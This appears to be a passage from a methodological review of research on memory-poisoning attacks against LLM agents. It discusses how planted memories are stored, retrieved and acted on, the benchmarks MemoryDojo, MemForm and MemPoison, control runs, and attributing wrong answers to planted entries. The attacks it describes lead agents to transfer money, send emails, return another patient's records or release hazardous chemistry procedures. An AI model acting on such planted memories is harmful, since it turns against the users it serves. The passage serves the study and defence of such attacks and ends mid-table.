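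In behaviour conversations unrelated to the planted memory, the closest-meaning search returned that memory 34% to 44% of the time when it could return 15 entries, and 3% to 6% when it could return five. The store held 40 to 60 entries, so 15 picked at random would include the planted memory 25% to 38% of the time. The 34% to 44% rate is therefore not much above chance, and reflects the number of entries returned more than any connection between the memory and the request.

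### Why the researchers separated the stages

Separate tests show where attempts fail and also avoid small samples. Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 agent-action memories, too few to reliably estimate what it does with them later. (The 15 seems to count memories saved under any of several versions of the attack, since the 6.5% in the table is 13 of 200.) Testing use on a full set of memories gave every model the same number of trials.

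The disadvantage is that Sonnet's 60% comes mostly from memories that it had declined to save. The memories it does save might be unusually convincing, in which case it would use them more often. An appendix to the paper follows the same memories through all three stages. Sonnet stored only three (3%) of the memories paired with related requests, then retrieved and used all three. With so few memories, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 29% to 100%, which includes 60%. How often Sonnet acts on memories it has chosen to save therefore remains unknown, although its end-to-end rate is clearly low.

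The next table compares two ways of getting an end-to-end rate for related requests. The first column of figures shows the appendix's storage rates multiplied by the separately measured rates of retrieval and use. The other columns show the rates the researchers found by following the same memories through all three stages. The appendix does not include DeepSeek.

| Model | Behaviour, separate rates multiplied | Behaviour, followed throughout | Agent action, followed throughout |
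|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 74% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70% | 69% | 66% |

Multiplying the separate rates gives a lower figure than the end-to-end rate for four of the five models, as it would if models more readily used the memories they had saved. This is weak evidence, because each rate comes from about 100 trials and could be off by up to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.5 also stored every behaviour memory in this sample, so selection at the storage stage can't explain why it has the largest gap between the two figures. For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rates were at most 1% for behaviour and 5% for agent action.

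The end-to-end figures combine retrieval by a separate language model with storage rates close to those of models that saved memories with their own tools. The end-to-end rates would probably have been lower if a separate manager had also done the saving, since Sonnet, for example, stored only 13.6% of behaviour memories that way. The appendix's storage rates also don't always match the main results. GPT-5.4 stored 80% of the agent-action memories in the appendix and 97% in the main table, so readers can't reconstruct the end-to-end rates from the main tables.

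### Persistence and propagation over many sessions

Testing a planted memory with one later request shows whether it can work, but not how long it lasts. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session is one task in office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging. Ninety-three sequences stay within one kind of work, 31 mix all four, and 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations. In most tests, the planted text appeared only during the first task, so it could affect later tasks only through the agent's memory.

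The researchers ran the sequences with five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti keeps a graph of facts, Mem0 extracts short facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the original session. Letta keeps searchable archives and a small "core" memory that is always in the context.

Two measures describe the later behaviour. Let z be 1 for a session in which the agent does what the planted text asked, and 0 otherwise, leaving out the session in which the text appeared. Then

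behavioural reach = (sequences with z = 1 at least once) / (all sequences)

task-level behavioural reach = (later sessions with z = 1) / (all later sessions).

The table gives the results for sequences within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and planted text that the researchers had not yet tuned.

| Memory system | Sequences where the text was stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Of those, sessions where the agent followed it | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
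|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Comparing Graphiti with Letta shows why both measures are useful. The planted text affected more sequences with Graphiti but about twice as many tasks with Letta, where it recurred more often within the sequences it affected. Behavioural reach is the better measure for judging whether an agent will ever make a particular payment, while the task-level measure is better for estimating the total number of bad payments. The task-level measure gives long sequences more weight because it pools the sessions from all sequences.

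Task-level reach differs mostly because the systems retrieve the planted text at different rates. With every system except Mem0, the agent followed the text in about 23% of the sessions that retrieved it. But more retrieval doesn't always mean the agent follows the text more often. In a later test with tuned text, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved it from Letta in every later session but followed it in 15.1%, while GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it in 72.2% and followed it in 46.3%.

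The retrieval rate in the table counts the later sessions of every sequence, including sequences in which storage failed, so it already reflects storage failures. Task-level reach is therefore the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate of following. Multiplying by the storage rate as well would count Mem0's storage failures twice and give 4.8% instead of 7.9%.

Yang and colleagues also traced whether the text came back from original entries or from copies. They call it persistence when a later session retrieves an entry saved after the first task, and propagation when it retrieves a copy written in a session in between. Of the sessions that retrieved the text, only 1% to 8%, depending on the system, retrieved copies alone, and the rest retrieved at least one original entry.

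After the researchers tuned the text, the average share of retrieving sessions with at least one copy rose from 28% to 50% across the five systems, and agents followed the text more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established practice. This is plausible, but causation could also run the other way, because an agent that follows an instruction more often will write more records of having done so. Deleting the copies and repeating the later tasks would help separate the two explanations.

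### Instructions and false facts

The planted items in *MemoryDojo* are instructions, such as to send a certain email, transfer money or recommend a particular hotel. The method of tracing entries and the finding that storage, retrieval and use can fail independently apply equally well to false facts, but the numbers are less likely to apply.

An instruction to send an email can take effect during almost any task, but the entry about Sydney matters only when a task depends on Australia's capital. If only two of 20 later tasks do, an assistant that gets both wrong has a task-level reach of 10%. For false facts, the denominator should therefore include only the tasks that the fact could affect. False facts may also differ at the use stage, because an agent might notice that an instruction to transfer money is unrelated to its task, while a false fact about the task's subject would not stand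 out in this way. Of these examples, recommending a hotel is probably the closest to a false fact.

Copies of a false fact may also be harder to find, because a new entry can depend on the false claim without repeating it. For example, an assistant that adopted the Sydney entry might save "Booked the user's flight to Sydney to see the national parliament". A judge model that checks only for the original meaning could miss this entry, and the study would then understate propagation.

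Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about false facts in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They wrote 540 false claims, each placing an invented person, product or other thing in a category, and tested the claims in groups of six agents. One agent promoted the claim while the other five judged whether to accept it. The agents exchanged messages, kept private summaries in memory, and searched a shared set of web pages to which they could add articles.

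In one experiment, the researchers removed the promoter after five rounds and let the others continue for five more. Acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility in either model tested, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. So a false fact can persist after its promoter is gone, as the instructions did. But the promoter's articles were still online, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the persistence came from private memory.

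Propagation was partly built into the design, because any agent that accepted a claim automatically published an article supporting it. Acceptance stayed high in a separate test in which those agents never published, which suggests that their articles were not essential to high acceptance. Yu and colleagues measured acceptance by asking the agents for their view of the claim, and did not test whether the agents relied on it in other tasks.

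### Empty and filled memories

A planted entry in an empty memory has almost no other entries to compete with, which is unrealistic for an assistant that someone has used for months. To test the difference, Yang and colleagues ran their 31 mixed sequences with and without an earlier history of ordinary conversations, which averaged 48 sessions and about 500 messages. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the history first, then with it.

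| Memory system | Stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 96.8% → 97.6% | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 96.8% → 100% | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.8% → 96.0% | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 49.2% → 47.6% | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
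| Memora | 97.6% → 96.8% | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The history hardly affected storage, but it cut retrieval by at least 40% in every system. For A-MEM and Memora, the agent still followed the text about 12% of the time once it was retrieved, so reach fell because the text had to compete for retrieval. Behavioural reach fell less sharply than task-level reach in most systems, because it requires only one success anywhere in a sequence.

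Letta went from the highest task-level reach to none. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. If so, the storage rate did not reflect the change because it counts text in the archives the same as text in core memory, which the model always sees.

In another test, on sequences within one kind of work, they planted tuned text halfway through instead of in the first session. Letta's task-level reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. Behavioural reach is less suitable for this comparison because text planted later has fewer sessions in which to take effect.

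In some set-ups, existing memories affect whether new ones are stored. Pulipaka and colleagues found only small differences for most models. But when a separate manager did the saving, the storage rate for Gemini's behaviour memories rose from 19% to 39% if the user already had ordinary memories. The researchers could not establish why.

A re-test of an earlier attack found a much larger effect from a much smaller memory store. Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that their attack, MINJA, could plant false records through ordinary user questions, with over 95% injection success and over 70% attack success on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) re-tested MINJA on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. The planted claim was that one patient's data had moved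 to another patient's number, so a successful attack returned the wrong person's records.

The experiment tested 50 versions of the claim, first with an empty memory and then with a memory holding six ordinary entries, two of them about the same patient. It also varied how many entries the agent could retrieve. The table shows how often the agent gave the wrong patient's data.

| Ordinary entries | Attack messages | Entries retrieved, at most | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
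|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The retriever ranked entries by how few character changes would turn their text into the new question. By this measure, ordinary questions about the same patient were closer to the new question than the planted entries were, so they could fill all three available places. With ten places, the agent probably retrieved the entire store, since the six ordinary entries and four attack messages total ten. The planted entries would then have been in the context, but the agents still used them less often than when the store began empty. Correct examples therefore seem both to crowd planted entries out of retrieval and to make agents less likely to use the ones they do retrieve.

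This re-test also shows why each stage needs its own measure. With GPT-4o-mini, "injection success" fell from 100% to 27% when the six ordinary entries were present. Sunil and colleagues attribute this to the retriever selecting the planted entries less often, so their measure of injection partly reflects retrieval. With Llama, injection success stayed near 100% although the attack never succeeded.

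The study used only one pair of patients and two fairly weak models, and several of its percentages can't come from 50 complete trials, which would give only even whole numbers. The study is good evidence that MINJA's success depends heavily on the state of the memory, but its precise rates deserve little weight. Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack.

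Zang and colleagues started with 1,000 ordinary memories, including some that contained the correct answers, and the agent retrieved only five entries at a time. Their attack still succeeded in 73.4% of attempts, compared with 0.35% when they planted nothing. They had tuned the planted text against a similarly crowded practice store, whereas MINJA's text was not designed for such competition. A filled memory can therefore defeat one planted text and still leave the assistant vulnerable to a better one. The protection depends on how many entries concern the same subject and how many the retriever returns, and the total size of the store does not reliably indicate either.

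## What the altered run is compared with

An adoption rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have given the planted answer anyway. The choice of comparison hardly affected Zang and colleagues' results, because the behaviour they wanted almost never appeared without planting. It matters much more when a study reports that planting changed 8% of answers, because ordinary variation between runs could change that many.

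The table lists five runs to compare with the altered run, in which the memory holds "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

| Comparison run | What the memory holds | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the clean run | Exactly what it held the first time | The model's answers vary from run to run |
| No memory | Nothing | The model would say Sydney, or doesn't know the answer, without any memory |
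| Clean memory | The user's ordinary entries | Having memories at all changes the answer |
| Sham memory | The ordinary entries and "The currency of Norway is the krone" | Any extra entry changes the answer |
| True statement | The ordinary entries and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | Any entry about the capital changes the answer |

The ordinary entries need to be the same in every run that has them, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that they can raise or lower storage rates by themselves. When the true statement concerns something the model can't otherwise know, such as how many playlists a user has, it also tests whether the assistant uses its memory at all. An assistant that ignores its memory will resist every false entry, and only its failure to use true ones will show that this is the reason.

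For private or invented facts, the run without memory gives a clean baseline. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer only from a shared memory. The models declined to answer in all 1,551 tests in which nothing had reached the memory. When a single false entry was visible, they stated it as fact in 97% to 99% of tests, so nearly all of that rate is due to the entry. Competing true evidence lowered the rate here too. In 160 tests with a true entry beside the false one, the models gave only the false value 15% of the time and both values another 29% of the time.

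With a sham memory as the comparison, the basic estimate is

effect of planting = P(planted answer | planted memory) − P(planted answer | sham memory).

This measure counts only answers that match the planted statement. As in the GRACE benchmark, a looser count can give a much higher figure. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% matched the planted answer and 36.2% were wrong in some other way.

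### When answers change by themselves

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions with a clean memory, then answers them again after a researcher plants false entries, and eight answers change. The researcher then repeats the clean run, and six answers change. Planting may account for only two of the eight changes, and even that is doubtful, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points if the two counts are treated as independent.

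Subtracting six from eight also ignores what the answers changed to. Suppose none of the original answers matched the planted ones. If seven of the eight changes after planting were to the planted answer, but only one of the six in the repeat was, planting raised the rate of planted answers by six points. If two of the eight and two of the six were to the planted answer, planting had no effect on that rate.

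A model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, and some of this variation is deliberate. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At zero it should always take the most likely token, but small differences in the computation can still alter the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared these probabilities across different processors and numbers of requests handled together. They varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all near 0 or 1. The answers most likely to change by chance are therefore those with intermediate probabilities, which are probably also the easiest for a planted statement to change.

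Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose the same option at least nine times on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and on 50% at 1.0. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 98% and 94%. The small model's accuracy barely changed between repeats, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancelled out. A study that counts the answers that changed after planting would include all of this variation, most of which a before-and-after comparison of accuracy would miss.

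Models differ in how much their results vary between repeated runs, so repeating a run with one model doesn't show how much another would vary. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the number of results that changed between two runs ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

A clean run and an altered run can also differ because they were done at different times. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what models do after a user has talked them out of a correct answer. Within one run, they sent each of 276 requests three times and got identical outputs for each. But Llama 3.2 3B recovered the correct answer in 7 of 46 conversations in an earlier period and 16 of 46 in a later one. Some technical settings had changed in between, so the difference wasn't pure chance, but settings could easily change between an old clean run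 and a new altered run too.

### Why a repeat can't replace a sham

Repeating the clean run leaves the model's input unchanged, but planting adds text, which can change an answer regardless of its content. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* with 150 tasks that require a model to call a software tool correctly. They repeated the tasks at a temperature of zero and made harmless changes, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but the changes affected which tasks it got right.

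The paper reports that these wording changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as plain repeats. This overstates the difference, because it compares variation in individual tasks with variation in whole-benchmark scores. The paper's task-level figures allow a fairer comparison (for pass-or-fail results, the share of results that differ is roughly the standard deviation squared). For Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.1% of results differed between identical runs and 2.7% between wordings. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the shares were 1.2% and 3.4%, and for Llama 3.3 70B both were about 1%. So a plain repeat would have underestimated the background variation for two of the three models.

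Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, used an unusually full set of controls, although they put the text in the context and not in a stored memory. Three models answered questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality. Besides a run with no passage, there were five kinds of passage:

- a false one that supported a wrong answer to the question,
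- a true one that supported the right answer,
- a false one written for a different question,
- a true but irrelevant extract from Wikipedia,
- filler with no content, as long as the average false passage.

The relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and the relevant true one raised it. The other three passages changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7-Flash lost 19 points on the moral questions after reading an irrelevant false passage. It lost 43 points with the relevant false passage, so nearly half of that loss may not be due to the specific claim. Without the irrelevant false passage as a control, the whole loss would have looked like the effect of the misinformation. For the other models and tasks, the controls make it fairly safe to attribute the loss to the specific false claim.

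A sham also has to resemble the planted entry closely enough that the model treats the two alike. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) corrupted an agent's experiences with either random text, including passages from *Moby-Dick*, or plausible wrong details. In one run with random text, the agent wrote 112 notes marking material as corrupted and stored nothing from the novel. When given plausible wrong details, it stored them as fact, and they did more damage than the random text did. Using the random text as a sham would have mixed the effect of false content with the effect of looking normal.

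### An example without repeats or a sham

Sakib and Das report that false entries changed 82 of 1,064 answers to questions about machine learning, cybersecurity and networking, and give the rate as 7.80%. But 82 of 1,064 is 7.71%. The count is probably wrong, because the separate rates for each model and subject imply 83 changes, which gives 7.80%.

The rates behind the average vary widely by model. Each model answered 266 questions, so the rates correspond to one changed answer for GPT-5.4 mini (0.4%), five for GPT-4o mini (1.9%), 20 for Gemma 2 9B (7.5%) and 57 for Phi-3 14B (21.4%). Phi-3 accounts for more than two-thirds of the changed answers.

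The measure counts any change of answer, including a switch from the right answer to the planted one, to another wrong answer, or from a wrong answer to the right one. Sakib and Das reason that the question stays the same, so the altered memory must have caused any change. That would follow if the agent always gave the same answer to the same input, but they report no repeat of the clean run and no temperature setting. Their clean memory holds neutral information, but they have no sham entries matched to the false ones. The agent also updates its memory after each question, so an early chance difference could affect later answers.

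Chance could plausibly explain some of the changes. Phi-3 changed its answers most often in cybersecurity (34.5%), where its original accuracy was only 60%, and least often in machine learning (17.3%), where it was 95%. This pattern would be expected if false entries work best where the model's knowledge is weak, but also if answers it is unsure of change without any false entry. GPT-4o mini changed only five answers, few enough for chance to explain them all. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the same request was repeated at a temperature of zero. However, outputs with different wording may still choose the same option.

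The result for GPT-5.4 mini is easier to trust. With only one change in 266, neither chance nor the false entries can have had much effect. This still doesn't show that the model resisted the entries, because the agent could answer without consulting its memory, and the paper doesn't report how often it retrieved them.

A second test in the same study uses a better measure. The agent first saw five examples in which the correct option was always C, and Sakib and Das measured how much more often it then chose C. The largest rise was for Phi-3 in cybersecurity, from 8 to 13 of 58 answers. Counting only choices of C excludes most random changes, but this test also needs a sham control, such as five examples with the correct answers spread across the options.

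### MemForm

*MemForm*, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, has much tighter comparisons. It tests whether an agent learns a bad rule from its memory. For example, a customer support agent should merge two tickets only if their account and order details match, but the altered memory leads it to merge tickets that don't match.

The same model forms the memory and later uses it. In most tests it reads records of past tasks and condenses them into a rule of at most 120 words. It then makes a decision with access to the rule but not the records. Pan and colleagues alter this process in five ways and compare each altered version with a matching clean one. The numbers of records in the table are averages.

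| Change | What differs between the clean and altered versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The rule that the researchers write directly into memory | The later task and how the agent decides |
| Evidence | Three of the four records are genuine in one version and invented in the other | The number of records and the genuine record both versions share |
| Scope | The mix of situations that the six records describe, so that a narrow rule looks general | The number of records, the later task, and the validity of each record |
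| Selection | Which four of nine records the system keeps | The nine candidates, the number kept, and the record both versions share |
| Path | The order in which the system processes six records | The records themselves and the method of updating |

Only Content and Evidence plant anything false. In the other three, every record is true within its scenario, and the agent reaches a bad rule because of which records it sees or when it sees them.

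The benchmark has 1,016 cases. Two reviewers checked all of them, and Pan and colleagues did not choose or revise cases based on whether the attacks succeeded. They turned the cases into 994 multiple-choice and 897 free-form tests, some with several questions.

Each question has a right answer and a planted one, and the model answers it with no memory, with the clean memory and with the altered memory. A question is eligible only if the model gives the right answer in both of the first two runs. The main measures are

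attack success rate = (eligible questions answered with the planted answer after the change) / (eligible questions)

coverage = (eligible questions) / (all questions whose right and planted answers differ).

The filter removes the explanation that the model would have failed anyway. The table gives the multiple-choice results, in percentages.

| Model | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Path | Average | Coverage |
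|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.8 | 71.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 84.3 | 95.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 91.6 |

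Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest error rate for every change, but it went wrong more than twice as often with a misleading selection of true records as with invented ones. The five changes use different materials, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, a low error rate with false entries doesn't guarantee a low rate with misleading true ones.

The clean memory in *MemForm* contains the right rule, so it is closer to a true statement than to a sham. There is no neutral memory, such as a rule of the same length about an unrelated task. The closest thing to one is an extra test of Path, in which Pan and colleagues processed the same records in random orders. DeepSeek failed to give the right answer 22.5% of the time with random orders, compared with 57.9% with the order designed to mislead it. For Claude the figures were 16.5% and 37.6%. The designed order therefore added about 35 percentage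 points for DeepSeek and 21 for Claude, well below the full failure rates.

Pan and colleagues did not independently repeat the main runs. They set the temperature to zero and reused saved responses for identical requests, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between cases, not between runs. Repeating the benchmark with different agent software changed individual multiple-choice rates by at most 8.4 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain rates as high as most in the table, but it could affect small differences between models.

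### What the filter leaves out

An eligibility filter can make random variation look like adoption. The clean answers to eligible questions are right by definition, so chance can only make the altered answers worse. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each independent attempt, regardless of its memory. The question has a 36% chance of passing two checks. If it passes, the model still has a 40% chance of getting it wrong in the altered run, even if the planted entry does nothing. Repeating the clean run on the eligible questions would show how often the model gets them wrong by chance. A stricter filter also helps. Luo and colleagues, for example, require every model to be right at least 80% of the time.

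Filtering also excludes questions a model is unsure about. This hardly affects *MemForm*'s multiple-choice results, where average coverage is above 91% for every model, but it matters for the free-form results.

| Model | Success among eligible questions | Coverage | Confirmed successes among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.4% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.7% | 79.0% | 56.0% |
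| Qwen3.8-Flash | 61.9% | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.0% | 68.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.1% | 69.4% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 57.3% | 37.2% |

Most of the questions excluded for DeepSeek failed the run without memory, including all 99 excluded from Evidence. The model needed its memory to answer these questions, which is what memory is usually for. The filter would also exclude every private fact, such as the playlist count. *MemForm* therefore measures how often a bad memory overrides a good default answer, but not what happens when the model has no default answer.

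Each model's success rate is also based on its own set of eligible questions, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. GLM-5.2 has a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Luna among eligible questions but a lower one among all questions, and DeepSeek and Qwen also switch order. The last column can't be used to rank the models either, because it counts every excluded question as a failed attack. If all the excluded questions were successes, Claude's rate would be 64.7%, higher than Gemini's confirmed 60.7%. Claude is probably less susceptible than Gemini, given the gap of nearly 49 points in the multiple-choice results, where few questions were excluded. But the free-form results alone can't establish this for the full set of questions.

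### Filtering by each model or by all models together

A joint filter keeps only the questions that every model answers correctly, so all the models are tested on the same ones. Dutta and colleagues used both a joint filter and a separate filter for each model. They started with 1,500 questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, which left between 1.5% and 20.9%, depending on the model. They then had a simulated user insist on a false answer and recorded whether the model adopted it.

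On their own eligible questions, the 2B, 4B and 9B versions of Qwen 3.5 adopted the false answer 89.7%, 82.6% and 55.4% of the time, a gap of 34 points between the smallest and the largest. On the 78 questions that all three had answered correctly, the gap was 45 points. Filtering the questions separately for each model had made the largest look less resistant by comparison, perhaps because its 287 eligible questions, against 97 for the smallest, included harder ones on which its knowledge was less firm.

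The disadvantage of a joint filter is that the weakest model determines which questions remain. The 78 questions are about 5% of the original 1,500 and are probably among the easiest, so the results may not apply to less familiar facts. Dutta and colleagues also tested a small DeepSeek model that qualified on only 22 questions. Including it would have left at most 22 questions for every model. Adding or removing any model would change the results for all the others.

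Filtering questions separately for each model is therefore better for estimating how often a planted statement overrides what that model knows, while joint filtering is better for comparing models. A study can report both from the same data. For *MemForm*'s multiple-choice questions, a joint filter would keep at least 77% on average, even if no two models had failed the same question, so a fair comparison would lose few questions. For the free-form questions, it would keep at most 57%.

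Pan and colleagues compare four methods of updating memory within a single model, using only the questions that were eligible under all four. With DeepSeek, the misleading order succeeded 53.7% of the time under the standard method, 99.3% when the system gave newer records more weight, and never when the system processed all the records together. Differences in eligibility can't explain that range, because the model and the questions were the same each time.

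## Showing that the planted memory caused the answer

Comparing clean and altered runs can show that planting changed a model's answers overall, but any one wrong answer may still have another cause. Suppose a store holds a false entry naming Sydney as Australia's capital, and the assistant then gives a wrong answer. The retriever may never have returned the entry, or the model might have made a mistake anyway. The entry may also have displaced a true entry from the context, leaving the model without the evidence it needed. Planting would then have caused the error even though the model never adopted the false statement.

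### A write, a read and a use

*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can steer chemistry and materials agents into releasing complete procedures for making hazardous substances. In its memory tasks, a misleading note about a project enters the agent's memory before an apparently ordinary request. A run counts as memory poisoning only if the log shows a write to memory, a later read, and behaviour that uses the note as project context, so the final answer alone isn't enough evidence.

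This standard excludes cases where the entry never reached the model. It is less effective at ruling out the other explanations, because an agent can read an entry and still act for a different reason. The four models tested released a complete procedure in 34 of 96 runs of the memory tasks (35.4%), but they also did so in 23.6% of runs where the attacker used only conversation. The logs can't show how many of the 34 releases depended on the entry.

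*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) proves a general limit on working out causes by observation. Suppose either of two memory entries could have caused a harmful action, and both are equally likely at the outset. Let ε be the total variation distance between what an observer would see in the two cases, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. Any method of guessing the responsible entry from observation is then wrong with probability of at least

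(1 − ε) / 2.

If the two cases look almost alike (ε = 0.1), the guess is wrong at least 45% of the time. Two retrieved entries that both name Sydney would be hard to tell apart this way. To find out which one affected the answer, a researcher has to change the memory and rerun the request.

### Removing one entry

Gao and colleagues do this in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases. Each case has ordinary background, one or more planted entries, and a later request for which the right answer and the planted answer are both specified. They ran the cases with and without the planted entries on ten models and three kinds of memory store, with the retriever returning three entries at a time.

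A program then compared the words of each response with the two specified answers. It labelled a response "ambiguous" if it partly matched one or both answers but did not clearly favour either, and "unclear" if it matched neither well enough. The table gives the averages for undefended memory. The paper doesn't report the percentage of planted answers in clean runs or of right answers in altered runs, but each can be found by subtracting the other categories from 100%.

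| | Right answer | Planted answer | Ambiguous | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 94.4% | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Altered runs | 27.7% | 62.6% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The models almost never gave the planted answer in clean runs, so they would have made very few of these mistakes in the altered runs without the planted memory. The corruption rate was 62.6% with ambiguous and unclear responses kept separate, and would have been 72.3% if every response that wasn't right had been counted as corrupted.

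The measured corruption rate may still be somewhat too high. Two people labelled a sample of 800 responses, and the researchers compared the program's labels with theirs where the two people agreed. The program correctly labelled all 193 responses that both people considered planted answers, but it also labelled 63 responses as planted answers that both considered ambiguous.

For the removal test, let r be the response when the model sees all the retrieved entries, and r₋ᵢ the response when entry i is missing but everything else stays the same. The influence of the entry is

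Δᵢ = s(r) − s(r₋ᵢ),

where s is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a response matches the planted answer. If the model says Sydney with the entry and Canberra without it, Δᵢ is close to 1. If it says Sydney either way, Δᵢ is 0.

The next table shows what happened when Gao and colleagues removed all the planted material from the context. It covers only runs in which that material had been stored and retrieved.

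| Planted material | Planted answers before removal | Planted answers after removal | Planted answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 37.4% | 1.1% | 95.7% |
| Several entries that mislead only together | 86.2% | 1.8% | 88.9% |
| An entry that matters only in a certain situation | 53.9% | 3.0% | 92.2% |

This is strong evidence that the planted material caused most of these answers. But it doesn't separate adoption from crowding out, because removing an entry from the context leaves its place empty. The researchers therefore also deleted the planted material from the store and reran the retriever, so that other entries could fill the space. If crowding out had been important, many more answers should have recovered. After deletion, 96.4%, 90.5% and 93.1% of the answers became right, only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points more than with removal from the context. Crowding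 out seems to explain few of the planted answers, although the two sets of figures come from separate experiments.

Gao and colleagues also use removal to classify what happened to each planted item when a defence was in place. The defence may have blocked the item, the retriever may have missed it, or the model may have received it and either been influenced or not. They count any fall in the score after removal as influence, however small. This is a weak threshold, because a response can change slightly between identical runs.

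*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) describes a safer procedure that repeats the original run three times and removes entries only if the harm recurs. Repeating the run without the entry would be just as useful. Replacing the removed entry with a sham entry would also help.

### Removing two entries

Removing one entry at a time can give the wrong result when several entries matter. Suppose an assistant's ordinary memory includes an entry that the user's sister lives in Canberra, and a researcher plants two more entries, "The user's sister has moved in with their brother" and "The user's brother lives in Sydney". The assistant is then asked where to send the sister's birthday card, and it answers Sydney. The assistant needs both planted entries to reach this answer, so removing either one changes the answer.

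Suppose the two planted entries are "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "Sydney is Australia's capital city", and either is enough to make the model answer Sydney. Removing just one of them doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there. A researcher who tested only single removals would conclude that neither entry had any influence, although together they caused the answer.

The solution is to remove both at once. Gao and colleagues compare the result with the two single removals using

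Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − [s(r) − s(r₋ᵢⱼ)],

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response with both entries missing. The table works this out for the two examples, taking s to be 1 if the model says Sydney and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Both entries needed | Either copy sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both entries | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Score with only the second | 0 | 1 |
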